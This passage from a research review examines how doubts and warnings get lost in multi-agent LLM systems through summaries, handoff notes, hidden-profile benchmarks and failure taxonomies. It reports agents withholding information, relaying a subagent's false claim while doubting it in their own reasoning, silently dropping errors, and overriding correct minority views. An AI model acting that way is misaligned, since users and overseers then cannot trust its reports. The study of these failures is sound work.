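Shi and colleagues distinguish between inheriting a doubt and working it out again. An orchestrator that receives only a "yes" can open the subagent's log, assess the risk itself and perhaps even find the fault. But the "yes" doesn't include the subagent's doubt or what caused it, so the orchestrator has no particular reason to open this log rather than one of fifty others. It treats the answer as a fact, and by the time something looks wrong, several later decisions may depend on it.

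The argument is persuasive for forms and commands, though even a form can have a second field for doubts. It is less persuasive for prose, which has room for words like "probably". The experiments support a narrower claim. A program reading a model's internal state could predict how much the model's answers would vary in meaning if it answered repeatedly, so some trace of the doubt exists before the agent commits to an answer. Agents that received a signal of uncertainty were also less overconfident, but neither result shows that a plain sentence could not have conveyed the doubt.

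Other evidence suggests that doubts can be lost even when there is room to record them. Hu's *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that memory notes dropped an "unverified" label from a claim in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, while summaries dropped it in 10% to 13%. The models writing the notes could see the label and could have copied it. So a missing slot explains some of the loss, and the rest comes from the same kind of rewriting that removed hedges from half of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains at the first hop.

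After compaction, a guess and an established fact can look the same. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes agents that cannot tell which entries in a summary record observations and which the summariser inferred. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. This figure alone doesn't show that summaries make failure more likely, because it covers only failed runs, and an agent with little else to go on will also follow its summary when it succeeds. The developers of one agent, Hermes, have noticed the problem and put a notice above every summary telling the agent to treat it as background, not as instructions.

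*CompAct-Bench* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much compaction hurts performance overall, using tasks that an agent had already completed without it. When agents had to continue from a summary, they completed 68.5% of the tasks with the best summariser and 56.7% on average. Some of those failures would have happened anyway, since an agent that succeeds once does not succeed every time. But the case studies include summaries that treated a question as settled too early and others that reopened one the agent had already settled. Both mistakes change how certain something seems, even when the summary keeps every fact.

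### Summaries of summaries

Most of these experiments examine one compaction at a time, but in Liu's chains of eight agents, each note builds on the one before. Across the six models, between 19% and 48% of what a single agent gained from its own experience was lost in the notes.

A handoff changes several things at once, and Liu separated them by adding two more kinds of chain. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of 5, on the ten worlds where its losses were largest:

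| What each attempt had to go on | Score |
| :- | :- |
| The same agent's whole history | 4.24 |
| A new agent with the full record of earlier attempts | 4.29 |
| A new agent with a 300-character note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| A new agent with a 300-character note written from the last note and one attempt | 1.65 |

The differences between neighbouring rows add up to the whole loss:

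4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent caused no loss. Cutting the record to 300 characters caused a loss of 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one added another 1.82, or 70% of the total. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The shares may not hold in other worlds, since Liu chose the ones with the largest losses. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the full record recovered about 61% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss.

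Longer notes also helped. With 1,500 characters instead of 300, GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chain scored 3.83 on the ten worlds, though 3,000 characters brought no further gain. Liu attributes this to longer notes having room for observations as well as conclusions, including odd details that no writer has yet recognized as important. The chain lost almost nothing on worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two attempts.

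Many concerns probably begin as odd details. Early in a long run, an agent might see a message that a disk is nearly full, and hours later find a backup log that stops partway through. Together they suggest that the backup ran out of space. But if a summary written in between left out the disk message as routine, the agent has only a short log with no obvious cause, and may not think that worth reporting.

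Liu recommends keeping the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Just storing the record is not enough. Salle and colleagues saved the whole history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but this did not improve on an ordinary summary on any of their three benchmarks, and one model did worse. The difference may be that Liu's summary writers had the record in front of them, while these agents had to decide to open a file. *Wait...what was I doing?* notes that an agent that does not know what is missing has little reason to look.

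### Planted warnings

None of these studies plants a safety warning in an agent's report and counts how often it reaches the person at the end of the chain. The experiments with limits come close, but those limits come from the user, who is entitled to give orders, whereas an orchestrator might reasonably decide that another agent's warning is wrong. The limits also come without a stated degree of certainty or a source, so the experiments can't show whether a summary would drop those details.

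In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a main agent tells the user when a subagent's report looks doubtful. They asked 14 models to summarise documents with the help of a subagent, which returned a five-sentence report on each document. In each report, the experimenters had replaced one main claim with a false one. For the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, the false claim was that the Transformer relies on convolution, when it is famous for relying on attention.

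The main agents repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 22.5% to 61.4%. They often had no way of knowing the claim was false, because they never saw the document. But models also adopted the false claim 26.8% of the time on items they had answered correctly without help. In a harder test with questions about long documents, that figure was 91.9%.

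Yang and colleagues found cases in which a model questioned a tool's output in its reasoning, and even wrote down the right answer there, but gave the user the false one. Agents rarely warned users of the conflict. Better relaying would not prevent this loss, because the agent that has the doubt never reports it.

Agents adopted fewer false claims when they were instructed to verify what tools return, and their accuracy barely dropped when the tools were right. But an agent can also avoid a false claim by leaving it out without telling the user. The user then gets a correct summary and keeps trusting the subagent that made the mistake.

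## Tests in which each agent holds a different piece of the evidence

Most of the experiments so far test an agent that passes on or condenses a message it already has. A concern can also be lost earlier, when the agent that found the problem never mentions it, or later, when the reader receives it but ignores it in making a decision. Both failures appear in the logs of working systems. Researchers can also produce them deliberately by dividing the evidence among several agents so that none can find the right answer alone.

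### Four reasons to start and seven to wait

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, devised this kind of test for people. They begin with an imaginary group of three that has to choose between two options, with seven facts in favour of one and four equally convincing facts in favour of the other. Suppose the group consists of three subagents deciding whether to start the migration:

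| Who is looking | Reasons to wait | Reasons to start | Better option |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Each subagent | 3 (1 that all know, 2 of its own) | 4 (all shared) | start |
| All three together | 7 | 4 | wait |

Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because only someone with everyone's facts can see the case for the better option. If the subagents vote without discussion, they all choose to start. A discussion could correct the mistake, since each has two reasons to wait that the others don't have.

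Stasser and Titus gave two reasons why it often doesn't. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If everyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all three know has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The second is that people mostly bring up facts that favour the option they already prefer, which here is the wrong one.

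In their experiment, groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When each student read only two of that candidate's eight good points, 18% did, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information. Every group that still chose correctly had at least two members who favoured the best candidate from the start. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 such studies, in which groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups that shared all of it.

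### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the tasks. The researchers kept a task only if agents with all the facts got it right at least 80% of the time, and agents with divided facts got it right at most 20% of the time before any discussion.

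In one of the hand-written tasks, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain: over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill. They all know that both towns are ready to take people in, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. Each leader also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
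- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the village should take the driveway up the hill. But most of the facts look harmless alone, and the agent that holds the fact about the truck has no obvious reason to mention it.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. The agents voted, discussed the problem in short messages and voted again. After discussion they were right 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7%. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%, 31 points below its own score with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its score with all the facts reliably predicted how well a group of its agents would do.

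These models date from 2025, but the gap has not closed since. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1% on the same tasks after an ordinary discussion and 95.4% when given all the facts.

Li and colleagues then varied the conditions, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Instructions made some difference:

| Instruction to the agents | Correct after discussion |
| :- | :- |
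| Be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Others may have different information | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% |
| (For comparison: all the facts, no discussion) | 73.3% |

Accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds of discussion to 23.3% with fifteen, then fell to 13.3% with twenty. The researchers suggest that further discussion entrenches a wrong consensus, but with only three tasks, the fall could be due to chance.

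Larger groups gained less from talking. The gain was 34.8 percentage points with three agents, 25.0 with four and 0.6 with seven. The decline was uneven, with groups of six gaining more than groups of five. Each size also had its own tasks, and every size except four had only five to seven of them. Part of the decline may also come from the tasks themselves, because the generated ones require every private fact and larger groups have more facts to share. If each fact had an 80% chance of coming up, all three would come up in 51% of three-agent discussions, and all seven in 21% of seven-agent discussions.

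With one agent designated as a critic and instructed to dissent, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Why the facts stay unsaid

To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to reason about them, Li and colleagues had software add all of each agent's facts to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. Having an extra agent summarise the discussion after every round raised accuracy only to 24.1%. The agents could therefore reason from the evidence once they had it, but they had failed to share it.

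The researchers think agents do poorly because they don't consider what others might know but haven't said, so they settle on the facts that everyone has and never ask for more. Agents in the more successful groups did notice that others had different information, and made remarks such as "Your point about the dam is new to me". This is probably part of the reason, but agents that were told that their information differed still got only 36.7% right.

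The format may explain some of the rest. The standard prompt asked for one or two sentences per turn, so an agent that used them to make a recommendation had no room for evidence. A short procedure worked much better. Each agent first shared one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, and later summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 got 80.0% right, without any hint that the agents had different information.

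*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents said in two-round discussions of the HiddenBench tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a text search found that agents stated their private facts in full in only 1.7% of cases. The search would have missed paraphrases, so the true share is higher, but the decisions suggest that agents shared little of the evidence. A model chose correctly 25.6% of the time after reading the whole transcript, 35.9% with no record of the discussion, and 89.7% with all the facts. The transcript presumably lowered accuracy because it was full of shared facts, which point to the wrong answer in these tasks, and even a faithful summary of such a discussion could not have corrected the decision.

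Imel and colleagues also tried telling agents to state their evidence before recommending anything. This raised the accuracy of decisions made from the transcript by 30.8 points for the small model Llama-3.1-8B but had no detectable effect for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Asking before the report is written

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three requirements for agents that hold different evidence. The form of message must be able to carry the information the decision needs (*sufficiency*), the sender must pick out the relevant evidence (*selection*), and the receiver must use it correctly (*utilisation*). The HiddenBench agents mostly failed at selection.

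Choosing what to send is hard without knowing what the receiver needs. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had an error code, and another had a manual that stated, for each of 16 or 64 codes, whether the machine needed service. Messages could total no more than 64 tokens. When the agent with the code asked about it first, Qwen3.5-27B answered all 100 cases correctly. Without that question, a program sent as many manual entries as would fit, and the model answered 74 correctly.

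Even 74 overstates how well the second method did, because the message contained the relevant entry in only 29 cases and the model had to guess between two answers in the rest. Both methods scored 100 out of 100 when the code was public from the start, so the difference came from knowing what to look for.

A subagent usually has the same problem as the agent with the manual. It reads dozens of files and writes one report, without being told which details will matter to a decision made two hops away. If the orchestrator's prompt includes the question "Which tables does the backup log list, and is any missing?", the subagent can answer in one line. Without the question, it has to guess that the last line of the log is worth mentioning.

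The advantage of asking disappeared when a program compressed the manual so that all 64 entries fitted into the message, so asking matters most when space is short. The advantage also depends on the agent actually asking. Google's small model Gemma-4-E4B left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, slightly fewer than the 37 it got without asking. Asking also used more computation. With Qwen3.5-27B, an exchange that began with a question used about 12,200 tokens in total, compared with 4,700 for the single message.

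An orchestrator also cannot ask a precise question about a problem it has not thought of. Babu and colleagues tested more open requests. After every message in a discussion, their software selects what the group needs next, such as a new fact or a challenge to the leading answer, and which agent should supply it. Requests for facts go to the agent that has said least, because it is the most likely to have facts it hasn't shared. Across 12 models, average accuracy on HiddenBench was 83% with the best version of this software, compared with 26% when agents took fixed turns. When the researchers removed each kind of request in turn, accuracy fell most without the one that asks a quiet agent for its most telling facts. The software uses a lot of computation because it tries out the possible requests and compares the results before choosing one. But an orchestrator could simply end every prompt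 with the simplest version, "What did you see that the others may not have seen?"

### Two honest estimates that hide the answer

Asking doesn't help if the answer leaves out the evidence. In Chu and Shen's example, a customer has ordered a part with one of two types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type the company delivered. Both types are equally likely, and the delivery does not depend on the order. Call them round and square, and have each agent estimate the chance that they match:

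| Ordered | Delivered | Match? | First agent's estimate | Second agent's estimate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| round | round | yes | 50% | 50% |
| round | square | no | 50% | 50% |
| square | round | no | 50% | 50% |
| square | square | yes | 50% | 50% |

An agent that sees a round connector on the order knows that the delivered one is round half the time, so it correctly estimates a 50% chance that the two match. The same holds for every other observation. Both agents are honest and perfectly calibrated, but the orchestrator learns nothing from their estimates. If they had reported "round" and "square" instead, it would have known for certain that the delivery was wrong.

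Chu and Shen call the information that disappears in this way the *reporting loss*:

reporting loss = R(P) − R(U)

Here P is the set of exact probabilities the agents report, and U is the evidence they saw. R(P) and R(U) are the lowest average log losses an ideal reader could achieve from each, combined with what everyone already knows. For the connectors, R(P) is 1 bit and R(U) is 0, so the reporting loss is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question allows. Like the loss per hop that Ao and colleagues calculate, this loss is permanent for anyone who has only the estimates.

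Sometimes the reporting loss is zero. Suppose three sensors are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the machine had a 50% chance of being faulty before any readings. If all three indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70% chance, or odds of 7 to 3. An orchestrator that multiplies the odds gets (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, or a 93% chance of a fault, which is the same answer it would get from the readings themselves. An orchestrator that averages the reports gets 70% and wastes most of the evidence. Reporting loses nothing here because each reading is equally strong evidence whatever the other sensors show. In the connector example, "round" isn't evidence either way until it is combined with what the other agent saw.

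The loss also occurred with real models. In a longer version of the task, with requirements for capacity and temperature as well as the connector, combining the agents' probabilities by the multiplication rule gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications themselves gave 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better estimates would not have helped.

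A subagent that reports a risk score instead of what it found can lose a warning in the same way. Suppose one subagent finds that the backup log stops before the last table. That table usually holds temporary files, so the subagent reports a 10% risk. Another subagent finds that someone moved the customer orders into the last table in March. It has no reason to doubt the backup, so it reports a 5% risk. The orchestrator sees two low scores and starts the migration. Both scores were reasonable, but the two findings together show that the customer orders have no backup.

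Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* while designing groups of agents to forecast events. They argue that sharing a probability doesn't show the other agents which documents are behind a disagreement, and in practice pulls their estimates towards it. Their agents instead exchange arguments with the supporting documents attached, and don't see each other's probabilities. This suits forecasters who are about to revise their own estimates, but an orchestrator that has to decide how urgently to act also needs to know how sure the subagent is. A report on the backup should therefore include both what the log shows and how confident the subagent is in its interpretation.

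### Facts that arrive and lose the argument

A complete message can still lead to a wrong answer. In the largest version of the error-code test, the message held an entire compressed manual of 1,024 entries, and Qwen3.5-27B still misread it in 3 of 25 trials. With eight times the allowance for reasoning, it got all 25 right. When the agent with the code asked first, the model had only one entry to read and got all 25 right even with the smaller allowance. Finding a warning in a dense report may take the same extra effort, and an orchestrator combining twenty reports may not make that effort.

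Readers can also understand a fact but give it too little weight. Imel and colleagues wrote 60 decision problems with twelve facts each. In one, a hospital is choosing a supplier of scanners. One supplier's scanners have never failed an electrical safety check, but its engineers took nine days to respond to urgent repair requests. Both facts are true and relevant, but they support opposite choices. The researchers gave a model all twelve facts, with labels showing which agents had stated each one. The evidence always favoured the same supplier by the same margin, so the labels should have made no difference.

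The labels made a large difference. When each fact in favour of the right choice came from a single agent and the misleading facts came from all four, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time with the labels and 97.2% without them. The model had treated repetition as confirmation, although the experimenters had given the same fact to every agent. Something similar could happen in the migration if three subagents read the same status page and each report that the backup job finished. If a fourth opened the log and reported otherwise, it would seem to be outvoted three to one, although the only two sources are the status page and the log.

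People give repeated information extra weight even when told to ignore the repetition. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played participants a recording about applicants for a room in a shared flat. One applicant had six strengths and two weaknesses, and another had three of each. Without repetition, participants rated the stronger applicant 60 out of 100 and the weaker one 46. When the recording repeated the weaker applicant's strengths and the stronger one's weaknesses, the ratings were 55 and 56. Participants told to ignore repetitions rated the stronger applicant 55 and the weaker one 60.

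An orchestrator shouldn't always side with a subagent that is alone in reporting something. Doing so looks like a good rule on HiddenBench because the benchmark's private facts always point to the right answer. With only the private facts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 91% of the time, about 20 points more often than with all the facts. When Imel and colleagues made the misleading facts the private ones instead, a summary that gave priority to the rarest facts led to the right choice only 18% to 40% of the time. Removing the labels also lowered Qwen's accuracy in that arrangement. A warning from one subagent may be wrong, but the orchestrator can open the log to check it without first believing it.

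### Groups that talk and subagents that report

All these agents were cooperative, and none had a reason to hide or play down bad news. The tests also consisted of only one discussion or a few messages, so they can't show how often a fact, once stated by an agent, would be retained as it passed through a long chain of agents.

In practice, subagents usually don't talk to each other. Each reports separately to an orchestrator that sent them to look at different things, so it has good reason to expect different findings. This removes the pressure of a group that has already agreed, so HiddenBench may exaggerate how often such a system misses the answer. But an agent in a discussion can hear that another is worried about the bridge and realise that its own fact about the dam matters, whereas the subagent that finds the truncated log writes its report without learning that the customer orders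 are in the last table.

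## Failure taxonomies drawn from recorded runs

In the group tests, researchers arrange the evidence so that agents go wrong if they don't share what they know. Records of other runs can show how often agents lose information when nobody has arranged the evidence this way. A *trace* is the full record of what the agents in a run wrote and did. Several research teams have read many traces and sorted the failures into types.

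The best-known list is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with more than 150 traces from five systems, including ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company, and AppWorld, in which a supervisor agent directs other agents that each operate one app. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours annotating them. The experts started without fixed categories, noted whatever went wrong, grouped similar notes, and stopped when new traces showed no new types of failure.

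Three experts then checked whether they could apply the list consistently. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of judgements on which the experts agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The experts scored 0.24 on the first five traces. After they had rewritten, merged and split the definitions, they scored 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of those two scores, so it rests on ten traces. A rare type of failure may have appeared in them once or never, so the experts could score 0.88 without agreeing on what it looks like.

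After the experts produced the categories, Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions and some examples and had it label the remaining traces, which made up most of the total. The final version of their paper, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces.

### Which losses have a name

The MAST taxonomy groups 14 failure modes into three categories: flaws in a system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. Three of the modes involve lost information: a sender withholds information, a receiver ignores input, or an agent suffers *loss of conversation history*, in which its context is unexpectedly cut off and the agent continues from an earlier point in the conversation.

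MAST has no mode for a relay that passes on a concern in a weaker form. In the migration example, a labeller might count the first orchestrator's "may have some gaps" as withholding, as poor checking, or as no failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case from a forecasting experiment. Agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Under MAST, this counts as inadequate checking, but the person who receives the forecast also doesn't learn that the evidence was thin.

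### The phone agent and the username

Cemri and colleagues illustrate withholding with a run in AppWorld:

1. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in to an app, using an email address as the username.
2. The phone agent opened the app's documentation, which said that the username was the account's phone number.
3. It tried the email address anyway, and the app replied that the credentials were invalid.
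4. The phone agent told the supervisor that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones.
5. After a few more exchanges, the supervisor marked the task as failed.

The phone agent correctly reported that the credentials were wrong but left out the cause, so a reader might well suspect the password. The supervisor could have asked what kind of username the app expected, and MAST has a separate failure mode for not asking for clarification. One missing fact can therefore be recorded as two failures, only one of which counts as withholding information.

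The phone agent also may not have known the information it is said to have withheld. If it had understood the documentation, it would have had little reason to try the email address. The trace shows that the agent had the line about phone numbers, but not whether it connected that line with the failed login. Liu raised the same difficulty about handoff notes.

### Shares of failures and shares of runs

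In the final version, information withholding makes up 0.85% of recorded failures, ignored input 1.9% and loss of conversation history 2.8%. Misalignment between agents as a whole accounts for about 32%, but this category mostly covers problems other than lost information. In the April 2025 version, more than two-thirds of it consisted of cases where agents failed to ask for clarification or acted against their own reasoning.

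The shares also changed a great deal from one version to the next:

| Version (2025) | Traces | Withholding | Ignored input | Lost history | All misalignment between agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| March | 151 | 6.02% | 4.71% | 2.36% | 31.4% |
| April | over 200 | 1.66% | 0.17% | 3.33% | 36.9% |
| October | 1,642 | 0.85% | 1.9% | 2.8% | about 32% |

Withholding fell to a seventh of its original share in seven months. Changes in the mix of traces probably explain much of this, because Cemri and colleagues added systems and changed some tasks between versions, and different systems fail in different ways. Some counts were also tiny. The percentages in the April version fit a total of 601 recorded failures, which would make its 0.17% for ignored input a single case. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks at handoffs, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because they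 differ between revisions. The share for the whole category has been much steadier than those of its individual modes.

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of recorded failures. Someone who runs agents would want to know the share of runs in which information goes missing, which is larger because one run can contain several failures. If a labeller counts each mode at most once per run, then:

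share of runs = share of failures × average number of failures per run

The March percentages are consistent with 382 failures in 151 runs, or about 2.5 per run. That would put withholding in 23 runs, or 15%. The April version implies about three failures per run, with withholding in roughly 5% of runs. If the final version also averaged three failures per run, its 0.85% share for withholding would mean that it occurred in about one run in 40. Readers could replace this estimate with a count for most of the traces, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* labels each failure mode as present or absent in 1,242 of them.

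### Rare or hard to see

These figures could mean that agents seldom lose information by withholding it. Withholding has its lowest share in the final version, which has by far the largest sample. A developer who wanted more runs to succeed would do better to work on more common failures first.

The other reading is that labellers miss most cases. The phone agent's omission was easy to spot because the documentation, the failed login and the incomplete report came one after another. In the migration, the labeller might have to notice that one of fifty logs stops early and that no later message mentions it. On ten traces that the experts had also labelled, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. Those figures are averages over all the modes, and an omission is probably harder to notice than a repeated step or a crash. Automatic checks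 can also miss omissions. *Maat* detects withholding by testing whether a message contains all its required fields, which would catch a missing deadline but not a missing warning that had no field.

Labellers may also overlook withholding when a run turns out well. In the final version of MAST, withholding appears only in failed runs. Perhaps it is always fatal, but it seems more likely that labellers look for missing information only when something has gone wrong. If the migration goes smoothly and nobody needs the backup, the run looks like a success even though the subagent never mentioned the fault. *MASIF* (2026), which catalogues failures that don't stop a run, finds that a run's outcome does not settle whether it contains such failures. In one of its examples, an orchestrator restarts a search because it hasn't noticed that another agent has already found the right web page. *MASIF*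 classifies this as a misunderstanding, though under MAST it could well count as ignored input.

The most important reason for caution is that the tasks, which included writing a chess game, solving mathematics problems and fetching contact details, gave agents few concerns to report. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 runs contain something that one agent urgently needs to tell another, and that the agent withholds it in 25 of those. Withholding then occurs in only 2.5% of runs, even though agents withhold urgent facts half the time. MAST's figures are compatible with that, and with the poor results on HiddenBench, where every task depends on facts that only one agent has.

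Withholding may also be less harmful in the systems MAST covers than elsewhere. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that their agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. An agent in a shared workspace may find the backup log itself, which it could not do if it had only another agent's message.

The runs in MAST used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. Newer models probably fail less often at most of these tasks, but the share of failures due to withholding could still rise. If every other kind of failure became half as common and withholding stayed the same, withholding's share would rise from 0.85% to about 1.7%.

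### Debates that end with the wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates, in which the agents can usually read each other's reasoning. Most debates had three, five or seven agents. Each agent first answered a question alone, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise its answer over up to five rounds. The questions covered finance, medicine, ethics, programming and general knowledge. All the agents used open-weight models from 2025 or earlier.

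Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. Pitre and colleagues used language models to help classify what went wrong in these 3,211 debates, allowing several labels for each. They found a recovery failure in 94.9%, meaning that the group did not detect or repair an error, or abandoned a better answer it already had. This high rate is not very surprising, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer after several rounds has almost by definition failed to recover from something.

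Their comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly is more informative. At least one error turned up in 91.2% of the successful debates, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that nothing went wrong on the way. These are the shares of debates with each kind of failure:

| Failure | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
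| Recovery failure | 37% | 94% |
| Any failure in reaching consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made about as many errors of reasoning and evidence as failed ones, but they corrected more of them. Some of the difference may come from the labelling, because the model's prompt for failed debates stated that the group had failed, whereas its prompt for successful ones hid the outcome. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps. A gap as wide as 8% to 60% is unlikely to be entirely due to the prompt.

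They recorded poor information sharing in only 29 of the failed debates (0.9%). In 494 debates (15%), the agents ignored a useful correction, contradiction, test result or warning. This is about as close as any of these taxonomies comes to counting ignored warnings, though it combines them with other signals. The debate format helps explain the difference. The agents were usually answering the same question and could read each other's explanations, so they had little opportunity to withhold a fact.

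A system can force its agents to deal with objections. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that a run normally ended only once the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had satisfied every review. ChatDev then got 13 of 32 programs right, up from 8. The new rule also gave the agents more attempts at each program, which may explain some of the improvement.

### One right agent among seven

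An agent that disagrees with the rest of its group is in much the same position as the subagent that found the faulty backup. Pitre and colleagues counted the debates in which a minority had the right answer at the start, and checked whether the group ended up with it:

| Agents in the debate | Correct minority, right final answer | Correct minority, wrong final answer |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 3 | 7.87% | 11.37% |
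| 5 | 4.11% | 14.67% |
| 7 | 2.50% | 17.70% |

The two columns add up to about a fifth of all debates at every group size, so a correct minority was about equally common in small and large groups. But the final answer was right in 41% of these debates with three agents and only 12% with seven. One likely reason is that a lone correct agent has to persuade six others instead of two. The larger groups also included different models, which could have affected the result. However, the number of suppressed minority answers also rose when Pitre and colleagues compared group sizes on the same questions.

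Larger groups were no worse overall, and they corrected a wrong initial majority in 22% of debates, compared with 20% for groups of three. But they were also more likely to override an agent that was right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this, because accuracy differed little between three agents and seven.

Suppression was most common on ethical questions, at 29% of debates, and least common on medical exam questions, at 2%. Pitre and colleagues describe the medical discussions as more evidence-based. A dissenter who can cite a textbook probably has a better chance of being heeded than one who offers only a different judgement. Likewise, a subagent that quotes the backup log would probably fare better than one that only says it is worried. Access to evidence also made the largest difference to accuracy. On two sets of questions that required combining facts from several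 documents, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

The agents' stated confidence would do little to help a reader judge whether the final answer was correct. On a 100-point scale, it rose by 10 points during debates that ended in a wrong answer and by 6 during those that ended in a correct one, reaching averages of 89 and 93 by the last round.

### A brain scan and a two-to-one vote

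The same thing happens in systems that imitate a meeting of medical specialists. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six such systems on 14,400 cases made from benchmark questions, some text-only and some with medical images. A language model checked each step for ten kinds of failure without interfering.

In one case, an agent acting as a radiologist saw that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged, but two other agents read them as normal. The agent that wrote the joint conclusion followed the majority, so the answer contained the wrong finding. A doctor who read only that answer would have no reason to look at the scan again.

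The auditor found that the group suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases. That figure includes cases in which the agents agreed or no minority was right, so it understates how often a correct minority is suppressed when there is one. The rate was about 4% the first time a system combined the agents' views, and 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. Systems probably go on to another round mainly when agents still disagree, so the later rounds would contain more of the disputed cases, and the increase doesn't prove that more discussion makes suppression more likely.

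Trusting the specialist isn't a safe rule in general, though it would have worked for the brain scan. The auditor found that in 28.76% of cases, a system had treated an agent's role as a reason to believe it, without checking the image or the case notes. In a case about a pelvic scan, the agent writing the conclusion sided with the agent labelled "Radiology" against two other specialists because of that label. These agents may all run on the same model, so the label doesn't guarantee greater skill. Agents also repeated their initial views in 98.42% of cases, so discussion usually didn't lead them to re-examine the evidence.

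A summary can also hide a disagreement when everyone has chosen the same answer. In another case, three specialists picked option E but used incompatible rules for judging how far a cancer had spread. The agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A doctor would see three specialists in agreement and would not learn that at least one had used the wrong rule.

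These rates are approximate because the auditor makes mistakes. Medical experts checked 400 of its judgements, half of which had flagged a failure. They rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures among the 200 unflagged cases. Zhu and colleagues report from this test that the auditor detects 96.5% of failures, but the share is probably lower in the full set, where unflagged cases are far more common. If the same error rates applied to suppressed minority views, the auditor would have correctly flagged suppression in 3.9% of all cases and missed it in another 2.8%. The true rate would then be about 6.7%, and the auditor would have found less than three-fifths of these cases. This estimate is rough because the error rates are averages over all ten kinds of failure.

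### Faults that developers notice

MAST, the debates and the medical audit all rely on benchmark tasks. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also draws on GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, for failures that people met while building and maintaining agent systems. Of these failures, 63% belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. A closer reading of 50 of them found 39 that MAST could not express.

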